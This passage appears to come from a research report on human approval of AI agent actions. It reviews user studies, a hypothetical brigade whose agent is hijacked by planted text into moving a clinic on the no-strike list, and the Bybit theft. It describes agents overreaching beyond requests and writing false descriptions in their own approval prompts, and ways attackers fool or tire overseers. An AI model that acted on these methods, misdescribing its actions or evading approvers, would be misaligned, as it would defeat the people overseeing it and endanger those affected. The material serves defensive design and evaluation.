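The halting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. When the agent wrote cover letters, 6.3% of users noticed the hijacking with the one-time notice and 40% with the alert. When it answered a question from web searches, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increase was smaller in the inbox task, from 9.3% to 15%, and in a travel task where the agent had secretly added ten dollars to a competitor's fare, from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Users can see an odd spelling in a letter at once, but they have to look up a fare to find out that it is false.

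The 60 people were spread over three sets of tasks, so each of these alert figures probably rests on about 20 people, and one person more or less would change it by five points. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger experiment that supports the explanation. In it, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An alert on the clinic's new grid reference would likewise make the brigade's operator stop, but it would not shorten the telephone call to civil affairs.

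### Does expertise help?

Technical professionals noticed less than other users under every warning. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. In their account, expertise leads professionals to focus on judging the quality of the agent's output and to assume that the agent produced it honestly, so good output strengthens their trust.

The data are too weak to show that professionals notice less than other users. Across all three warnings, professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and other users in 84 of 552 (15.2%), a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also did different work, since Li and colleagues gave the set containing the medical and programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. Professionals also did worse on each of the two programming tasks (0% against 8.1%, and 9.1% against 13.5%), but the percentages for other users correspond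 to only three and five people out of 37.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a silent defect that they missed in the other two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the trend is steep. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

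Other research also mostly suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0%).

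These results can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' explanation if expertise helps people notice only the faults that fall within it. A good programmer can see that a billing function mishandles refunds, but programming skill is less useful when the agent recommends a malicious software package whose name closely resembles a genuine one, as in one of Li and colleagues' tasks. At the brigade, an officer who has visited the clinic would catch the false coordinates more readily than one who is an expert in databases.

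### Confident after a miss

Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They recognised 32, or 45%, which is the more relevant figure because an operator at an approval gate only has to recognise a defect and refuse, not fix it. The programmers did much better than Li and colleagues' participants, but two of every three tasks contained some defect, far more than an operator would ever meet, and no attacker had chosen the defects to escape notice.

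Programmers who missed a defect were usually unaware of it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases, programmers did more than run the supplied checks, but they often chose checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they misread it.

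In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should come to zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. The programmer had to think of what might be wrong before a test could find it, which takes time. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, while the brigade's operators have 96 seconds.

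The programmers had little trouble with visible failures, but the experiment made these hard to miss. A comment explained what had gone wrong, and nobody could submit their work until the checks passed.

### Following the agent's path

Watching an agent work can help a person avoid manipulative designs but narrow what that person notices. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) reported on 22 people who used mock websites with such designs, including boxes already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others by watching a recording of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

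Tang and colleagues write that oversight reduced manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten. In four others, avoidance was already 100% and stayed there, and in the remaining two it fell. Averaged over the tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent.

The agent may account for much of that gain. When Tang and colleagues tested the agent, Operator, by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five come closest to an approval gate, because the agent left the decision to a person. On them, overseers avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and they lost nothing by skipping, whereas a military operator can't refuse a request that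 the headquarters needs without consequences.

Overseers often avoided the trick without noticing it. They stopped because the agent had done something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That is good enough for an approval gate, since a refusal blocks the action whatever the reason. But overseers reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, against 59% when working alone. That difference could be chance, and the interviews are better evidence that their attention had narrowed. Several people admitted looking only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

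### What could make an operator suspicious

In both experiments, people reacted when something conflicted with what they expected, such as a failed check, a second item in a shopping cart or a skipped page of terms. A hijacked request that looks competent has no such conflict for them to notice, and general wariness doesn't seem to make up for this. In one of Li and colleagues' analyses, people who said at the start that they often double-check AI noticed attacks no more often than people who said they seldom do.

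People who distrusted the agent during the task noticed far more, in 23% of tasks compared with 7%. But they rated their trust in the same questionnaire that asked what they had noticed. Someone who has just spotted a false diagnosis will naturally report less trust, so noticing may have caused the distrust, rather than the reverse.

The approval prompt could supply the missing conflict by plotting the old and new coordinates on a map of known sites. The brigade's operator would then see the clinic's name move onto an ammunition depot, a fault as easy to check as a misspelled word in a letter. The prompt could also show where each claim came from. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases where users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it. An operator would read "Confirmed by civil affairs"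 very differently beside a label that gives the source as a captured enemy ledger. Software outside the agent would have to write that label, because a hijacked agent could supply a false one.

### Caution reported and caution practised

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing a reminder or an alert, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. These participants were a minority, and the researchers did not test whether they became more cautious. Participants who missed an attack often trusted AI more afterward, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

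Dissanayake and colleagues measured behaviour after exposure. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the apparent speed of the decline is tentative.

The effect of feedback on results may last longer. After the first three tasks, the programmers learned which of their solutions had failed, and their success with silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. One programmer said afterwards that the results had made them suspect a trap. Everyone received feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain.

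Workplace training against phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails, has been tested on a much larger scale, with less encouraging results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month randomized trial in which over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation received simulated attacks. Anyone who clicked the link got a lesson or, in the control group, an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but people willing to finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

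Exposure may even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. After allowing for differences in how readily people click, they estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because people learned that a click does no harm. The effect largely disappeared when lessons used emotional or rule-of-thumb framing, or gave clear instructions for reporting a suspicious message.

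By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate fell from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year of simulations with immediate feedback. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the later emails may have been easier to spot. Ho and colleagues found that failure rates ranged from 1% or 2% to 30%, depending on the message.

Monthly emails are also a poor model for fake attacks planted among an operator's real requests. The fake attacks could come every shift, and operators could learn immediately which ones they had missed. This is closer to the feedback programmers received in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Thirty such tests among 600 requests, at 96 seconds each, would take 48 minutes of the operators' 16 hours.

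## Approving each action, automatic review and standing rules compared

Training is meant to improve how operators answer approval prompts. A headquarters could also change which requests reach them, by letting software decide some or by setting rules in advance for whole classes of request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both options with approving each action. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's task required 11 of them, such as booking the airport ride. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

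The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and left people to decide the other ten. People in the third group first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Some of the figures below are calculated from Yan's counts.

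| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

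After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gaps are slightly larger among the 94 people recruited before the addition.

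The automatic-review group gives the most direct evidence on whether fewer prompts help. The model sent all seven overreaching actions and only three legitimate ones to the user, and people approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They had eight fewer prompts than the per-action group and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, yet they refused no more of the overreaching actions. If the model had blocked the actions it flagged instead of sending them to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three of the 11 required actions.

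### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. If this group had refused prompts as often as the per-action group did, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did.

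Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. Cautious people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so less cautious people answered a larger share of them. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since actions stopped by "never" rules count as blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Their earlier opinions also did little to stop them from approving actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never do such a thing, set the rule to "ask", and then got the prompt. They approved 24.

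*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Some 22.4% refuse blanket permissions and want the agent to ask each time, which seems careful, but 33.6% admit that they have become less careful about requests over time.

Under the rules, prompts dropped from 18.0 to 10.9 per participant, but the participants' own choices removed only about two prompts each. Another five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for everyone in the group.

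### From 18 prompts to 300

The conditions of Yan's experiment favored per-action approval. People answered 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes, too few for them to habituate much, and requests that deserved refusal were common, at seven of the 18. But each of the brigade's operators answers about 300 requests in a shift, almost none of them hijacked, and Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after only 50 prompts.

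The overreach also came from the assistant itself, and the prompts described it truthfully, whereas an attacker would choose an action that looked like part of the task. On the other hand, some approvals probably reflected personal preference. In the per-action group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while between 21% and 35% approved each of the other six actions. For both reasons, 59.6% is a poor estimate of how often people would catch hijacked actions.

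Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what might happen at higher volumes. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews and 125 test actions, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though software then approves some of them by itself. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. The assumption that the reviewer catches everything at first is also generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

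An attacker could deliberately tire the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time if the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. If the software sends 26%, the attack fails until the number of harmless actions reaches about 100. An enemy could tire the brigade's reviewer the same way by filling the ledger with trivial corrections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

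The same document relays Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. This helps only if enough hijacked actions are still among them. Suppose the brigade exempted enough requests to keep its operators as fresh as Anthropic's testers were at the start, and this raised the catch rate per prompt from 5% to 17%. The overall catch rate would be 17% multiplied by the share of hijacked actions that still set off a prompt, so the change would catch more of them only if that share exceeded 29% (0.05 / 0.17). For innocent mistakes, the share might well be that high, but an attacker who knows which actions are exempt can use only those, reducing the share to zero.

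### Narrower permissions

A standing permission may cover cases that the person who granted it did not foresee. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower permissions. When an agent asks to search a folder for prices, the user can permit searches in that folder only. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again.

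In a study with 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered an entire tool. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a prompt because earlier permissions covered them. Yan's participants committed less readily, and only 26 of their 140 rules were decisive. The two measures differ, but the contrast makes sense because ConLeash's users were responding to a real request, while Yan's had to write broad rules for a day they hadn't seen.

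ConLeash improves the first of the five conditions, because it prompts the operator again when an action falls outside the permitted area. In records of 50 real working sessions, it flagged 278 of 291 such actions. But a flag only leads to another prompt, and 13 of the 16 participants said they normally use "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. An attacker can also stay inside the permitted area, for instance by changing the no-strike list if an operator has allowed edits to it.

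ConLeash has a stronger tool for this, a rule that no later approval can override. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from step to step, and the brigade could use similar tracking to enforce a rule that nothing from a captured document may change the no-strike list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that a stricter rule of this kind stops injections that aim at a single action. Under that rule, the system withdraws every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The proof doesn't cover a planner that is itself untrusted. The stricter rule would have the same drawback for the brigade as the privilege rule that David C relays, since the agent could no longer use captured papers to correct the records.

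### Approving the plan

Reviewing one plan instead of dozens of steps helps meet the third condition, since people seem to read plans (Claude Code's users reject 39% of them). Planning early can also keep an attacker from influencing the plan. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner sees only the user's instruction, so text planted in outside material cannot affect the list of expected actions. Software then checks the agent's actions against that list.

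The attacker can keep the steps the same and change a value inside one of them. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that the user intended but that goes to the attacker's account. A false grid reference for the clinic would likewise still fit the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in such a detail, while a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

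People can also trust a bad plan because it reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and card payments. Taking part in planning and execution helped them fix faulty plans and execution errors, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that plausible plans misled them.

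A compromise is to place a few checkpoints within the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where to put them by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo work after an undetected error. In a test with 48 people, checkpoints placed this way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They assumed that people can redo the work, but an attacker needs only one irreversible action between two checkpoints to do harm.

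### Showing what the action will do

Approval prompts could also describe an action's effects instead of showing the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to files. Some reports fell into both groups. Prompt injection was a factor in 21 reports. People report what they notice and find worth reporting, so these counts don't show how often approval prompts fail in ordinary use.

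Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, shows which files they affect, and makes them permanent only when the user agrees. It prompts the user before an action only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because a leak can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent saw the effects and reversed them itself. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job, and the changes stayed in the staging area for a person to judge. In the wider tests, a script answered the prompts, so those tests don't show how well people would judge the prompts.

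This design better meets the second condition, because the file system rather than the agent reports what changed. It also better meets the fifth, because the agent cannot make its changes permanent. But an attacker can still choose a change that looks proper. YoloFS would show the brigade's operator an accurate list of edits, including one that changed a few digits of the clinic's grid reference.

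In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that also state the consequence of an action. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right. The new prompt repeats the user's restriction and states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Software that records the agent's actions, rather than the agent itself, supplies that fact.

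Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, with 20 people using each version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

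Between the first and last versions, the catch rate rose by 31 points and the false refusal rate by only six, so people seem to have become better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones as well as more suspicious. Most of the gain came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer dangerous approvals to four points more.

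Stating the consequence improves the second and fourth conditions, and 33 seconds would fit within the brigade's 96. False refusals are a bigger problem because, at a rate of 14.2%, the operators would turn down about 85 honest requests in a shift to catch at most one attack. At the 3% rate assumed earlier, they would turn down 18. But half the requests in the experiment were malicious, and operators who rarely met an attack would probably refuse both honest and malicious requests less often.

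An attacker could still hide the harm behind a longer chain of steps. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests when they saw the full log, and also 7 of 30 when the prompt stated the consequence. The software must also find the consequence before it can display it, and in a separate test it recognised 107 of 120 violations. The action that runs must also be exactly the one that was approved, a requirement central to the Bybit theft. For the clinic, such a prompt could show where the new coordinates came from, but not whether the clinic had moved.

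### Rules of engagement as standing rules

Armed forces have long settled some decisions in advance through rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when they may use force. Commanders can keep some decisions for themselves and delegate others. Authority delegated in advance works like an "allow" rule, a prohibition like a "never" rule, and a decision the commander keeps like an "ask" rule. Yan's participants in effect kept four decisions in five for themselves, then approved two thirds of the requests they should have refused.

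Military staff might write better rules than Yan's participants, who wrote theirs in one short session, because staff can get legal advice, rehearse the rules against likely cases and revise them. None of the experiments above tested this. Soldiers can apply a rule that calls for judgement, such as whether someone shows hostile intent, but software can reliably enforce a rule only if it can check the rule's conditions. Someone also has to withdraw permissions that are no longer needed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke a permission once granted.

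Delegating authority to an officer also assumes that the officer is loyal, but an agent that reads enemy documents may be hijacked within hours. The attacker can then use every permission that headquarters has given the agent. Its "allow" rules should therefore cover only actions that headquarters could tolerate from an enemy, such as drafting a translation or flagging an entry for review.

The no-strike list is a standing rule. It spares officers the need to recognise a clinic under time pressure, and the attack in the ledger works by rewriting the list. The more a headquarters relies on standing rules, the more an attacker gains from changing one, so changes to the rules need stricter approval than the actions the rules govern. Few of the brigade's 600 daily requests would touch the list, and an operator would have time to telephone civil affairs about each of them.

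## The Bybit theft: approving what the screen showed

Strict approval of a few important actions can still fail if every approver sees the same false description. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept ether in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline, and no single person could move money out of it. On February 21, 2025, three executives approved what looked like a routine transfer from the wallet, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

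### What the signers saw and what they signed

According to Bybit (2025), the transfer was a scheduled move of ether to the exchange's hot wallet, an account connected to the internet. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, recounts that chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to sign it. About 30 minutes after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called him to say that all the ether was gone.

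According to Zhou's account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the signers used a web page from Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The page showed the correct receiving address, and its URL was Safe's. But the message that reached the signing devices was not the transfer shown on the page. A program stored on the blockchain controlled the cold wallet and enforced the three-signature rule. The message replaced this program with the attackers' own, which let them empty the wallet without further approval.

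The web page was a summary shaped by the attackers, and it described a routine transfer. Exchanges make such transfers often, so habit may have kept the signers from looking further, but closer attention to the page would not have exposed the fraud. The theft is a well-documented example of several approvers failing together, though it involved no AI agent and a catch rate can't be estimated from one successful theft.

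### Why three signers were worth one

Bybit required three signatures, but the attacker did not have to deceive each signer separately, because one supplier's code determined what they all saw on their separate computers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all of the signers used the same compromised signing page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the security firm Sygnia found the altered code on every computer involved in signing, and had found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems.

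Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying any one display. Suppose also that signers refuse every bad transfer that their display shows accurately and approve every bad transfer that it shows as routine.

| Arrangement | Chance that a bad transfer passes |
|---|---|
| One signer | 10% |
| Three signers with displays that the attacker must falsify separately | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Three signers with one shared display | 10% |
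| Three separate displays, plus a 2% chance that the attacker corrupts a component they all use | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1% |

With a shared display, the second and third signers add no protection. The last row is closer to many real systems, where screens look separate but depend on the same software. In that case, the shared software accounts for nearly all of the risk, and adding more signers would not bring the risk below 2%.

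Real signers also refuse some genuine requests, but this offers little protection against a false transfer that looks identical to a genuine one. If each of three signers independently refused 3% of genuine requests, together they would stop about 9% of genuine transfers (1 − 0.97³) and the same share of false ones. Staff would presumably resubmit a refused transfer that everyone thought was routine.

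Zhou signed last, after two colleagues had approved the transaction. Their signatures may have reassured him, but they had relied on the same page he did, so they were not an independent check. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025), in *The Bybit Incident*, conclude that requiring several signers does not guarantee security if attackers control what the signers see, and recommend validating each transaction through multiple independent channels.

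### Why the signing device did not rescue them

Bybit's signers already had a second channel for checking the transaction. Zhou signed with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key and has its own screen. Altering a web page does not change what that screen shows. According to CertiK, Zhou said he did not check the transaction data on the device before signing. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM for *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved without verifying the full details on their devices.

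Checking the wallet's display might not have exposed the theft. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) compares how a wallet would display the intended request and the altered one. Both displays consisted largely of long strings of characters that people can't read. The most important difference was a code for the type of operation, and Bybit had properly approved a transaction with the altered request's code that January. A careful signer who noticed the code could therefore have thought it was intended. Some devices can't show even this much, so their users have to sign blind.

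So the signers did not read the true description, and it is doubtful that they could have recognised the danger if they had. Reading the description and recognising the danger are the third and fourth of the five conditions, and extra signers help little with either unless the description is readable. Suppose each signer looks at the device half the time. If a signer who looks recognises 90% of bad requests, one signer catches 45% of them and three acting independently catch about 83% (1 − 0.55³). If the text is so obscure that a signer who looks recognises only 5%, one signer catches 2.5% and three catch about 7%.

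An earlier theft suggests that diligence alone isn't enough. In October 2024, attackers used the same kind of deception to steal about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project. According to CertiK, neither manual review of the web page nor simulations of the transaction could reveal the fraud. The simulations weren't an independent check because the attackers had compromised the developers' computers.

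Automated monitoring did not prevent the theft either. Bybit had an AI system for spotting suspicious withdrawals. Check Point, the security company where Barda and colleagues work, says its own system flagged the transaction as a critical attack in real time. But that system monitored the blockchain, where a transaction appears only once it has taken effect. Later estimates of the money recovered or frozen ranged from $40 million to somewhat over $100 million, a small part of the loss.

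### When the agent writes its own approval prompt

The attackers had to break into a software supplier to falsify what Bybit's screen showed. If an AI agent writes the descriptions on its own approval prompts, an attacker can falsify them much more easily, because a few planted lines can change what the agent writes. The operator then judges the request by the attacker's text. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that researchers have shown such faults in deployed agent products.

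Suppose the brigade responds by requiring both operators to approve any change to the no-strike list. Both read "Correct clinic grid reference, confirmed by civil affairs", and both have the same reason to agree. Sending the prompt to a phone wouldn't help either if the phone displays the same sentence. The agent couldn't tamper with the operator's answer, but it would still control what the operator is asked to approve.

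Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that then runs. Protection depends on where the safeguards are located, not on how many there are. A secret key stored on the agent's computer, however strong, adds no protection against an attacker who controls that computer.

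### Describing the action from the action itself

The remedy for a false description is to generate the description from the pending action, using software that the agent can't influence. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that fills in forms and clicks buttons in a web browser. On one test page, a button labelled "Save draft" sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. An ordinary approval prompt repeats the label. To produce the card, separate software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit. It displays them in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter, with refusal as the default.

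The software also marks a request as high-risk if it contains an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, or if the user asked only for information. When the form is submitted, the software checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved. This stops a page from showing one payee during approval and then sending the money to another.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Over 293 trials with five AI models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no gate, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The ordinary prompt did little to stop attacks that controlled its wording. The agents completed 77% to 80% of legitimate tasks in all three cases.

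The 0% is weaker evidence about how people would decide, because none took part. A simple rule stood in for the approver, and with the card it refused every request marked high-risk. The result shows that the software marked the right requests, but real operators might approve some of them. With the card in place, the agent still reached the harmful step in 76% of attack trials. If people approved 24% of the marked requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best of their prompts, about 18% of the attacks would succeed. If people refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 66% would succeed. Both figures are slightly too high, because the final comparison stops some attacks whatever the person decides.

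The marks would also be less useful to the brigade. In the legitimate test tasks, the user had named any outside recipient or amount, or the form went to an ordinary page on the same site, so there were few chances to mark a legitimate action as high-risk. But no operator has named the coordinates that an agent finds in a captured ledger, so a similar rule would mark every correction from captured papers as high-risk, whether forged or genuine.

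Kodathala and colleagues tested the same idea with 15 language models as approvers. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker and leaves it out of the description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown a card computed from the email itself. Over the whole test, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Unlike models, operators tire, so late in a shift they would probably catch far fewer than 98% of attacks.

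The card in this design shows the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted, whereas Anthropic removes such explanations from what its automated reviewer reads. An operator may need the explanation to understand an unusual request. But the enemy's claim about civil affairs would still be on the screen, and an operator in a hurry might read only that.

Showing the card on a second device made no measurable difference in these experiments, compared with having trusted software display it on the agent's own computer. This result makes sense if the agent misdescribes its actions but the computer is otherwise sound. If an attacker also controls the computer, the trusted software may no longer be trustworthy, and only a separate screen can show a true description. A headquarters worried about both kinds of attack needs both the trusted software and the separate screen.

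### Tying the approval to one exact action

Bybit's signatures were cryptographically valid for exactly the action that ran, but nothing ensured that the web page showed the signers that action. European payment rules cover both the approval and the display. According to Kodathala and colleagues' summary of the European Commission's 2018 standards, the code that authenticates a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either one voids the code. A thief who obtains a code for a €40 grocery bill therefore can't use it to send €4,000 elsewhere.

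Amount and payee describe most of what matters about a payment, but an agent's other actions can have more details to check. An email has visible and hidden recipients, attachments and body text, and an approver who sees only some of these may miss the harmful one. Kodathala and colleagues therefore convert the whole action into a standard record on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. Software on that computer displays the record and computes a short digital fingerprint, which changes if any part of the record changes. The user's phone signs the fingerprint, and the separate computer then runs only the stored action, once.

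For the brigade, such an approval would cover the name of the site and both grid references. The agent could not use approval for a corrected spelling to submit new coordinates, or use one approval to edit two entries. Investigators would also have a reliable record of what the operator approved.

Tying an approval to one action does less to meet the fifth condition, that a refusal is final, because the agent can propose a slightly different action and keep asking. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks that flooded a modelled human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against the group's full design.

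### Readable signing since the theft

A readable message on the signing device might have helped Bybit's signers, though better cryptography would not have. In May 2026, wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard for such messages. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) gives the standard's goal as "What You See Is What You Sign" and names the Bybit theft as one reason for the standard.

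Under the standard, someone writes a file for each blockchain program that explains what its functions do and how to display their values. A wallet uses the file to turn raw data into a readable sentence, such as an offer to swap 1,000 units of one currency for at least 0.42 units of another. Anyone can submit a file to a public registry. Independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet provider chooses which reviewers to trust.

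At launch, only a small fraction of the programs in active use had descriptions. The research firm Four Pillars counted 346 descriptions from 44 projects on May 7, 2026. Four Pillars also argues that the standard could have stopped the Bybit theft only if the signers had read the message on the device's own screen. Attackers who control a web page can falsify a clear sentence as easily as an obscure one. Ledger, which made Zhou's device and originally developed the standard, has its devices verify and display the description themselves.

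The registry is a shared component, like the one in the last row of the table above. A wrong description misleads every signer whose wallet relies on it, even if each signer reads it on a separate device. Independent reviews reduce this risk, but only if the reviewers examine the program itself and don't approve a description just because it sounds plausible.

Rivas and colleagues suggest reducing what signers have to judge. Bybit's staff mostly needed the wallet for transfers, but it could perform many kinds of operation. A wallet limited to transfers would have been easier to describe, and its signers could not have given away control by mistake. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. A rule that the cold wallet may only send money to the hot wallet could have blocked the theft without anyone reading the device. The brigade could likewise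 give its agent a tool that can only propose a change to one entry in the no-strike list, rather than one that can rewrite the whole list.

### True descriptions and false reasons

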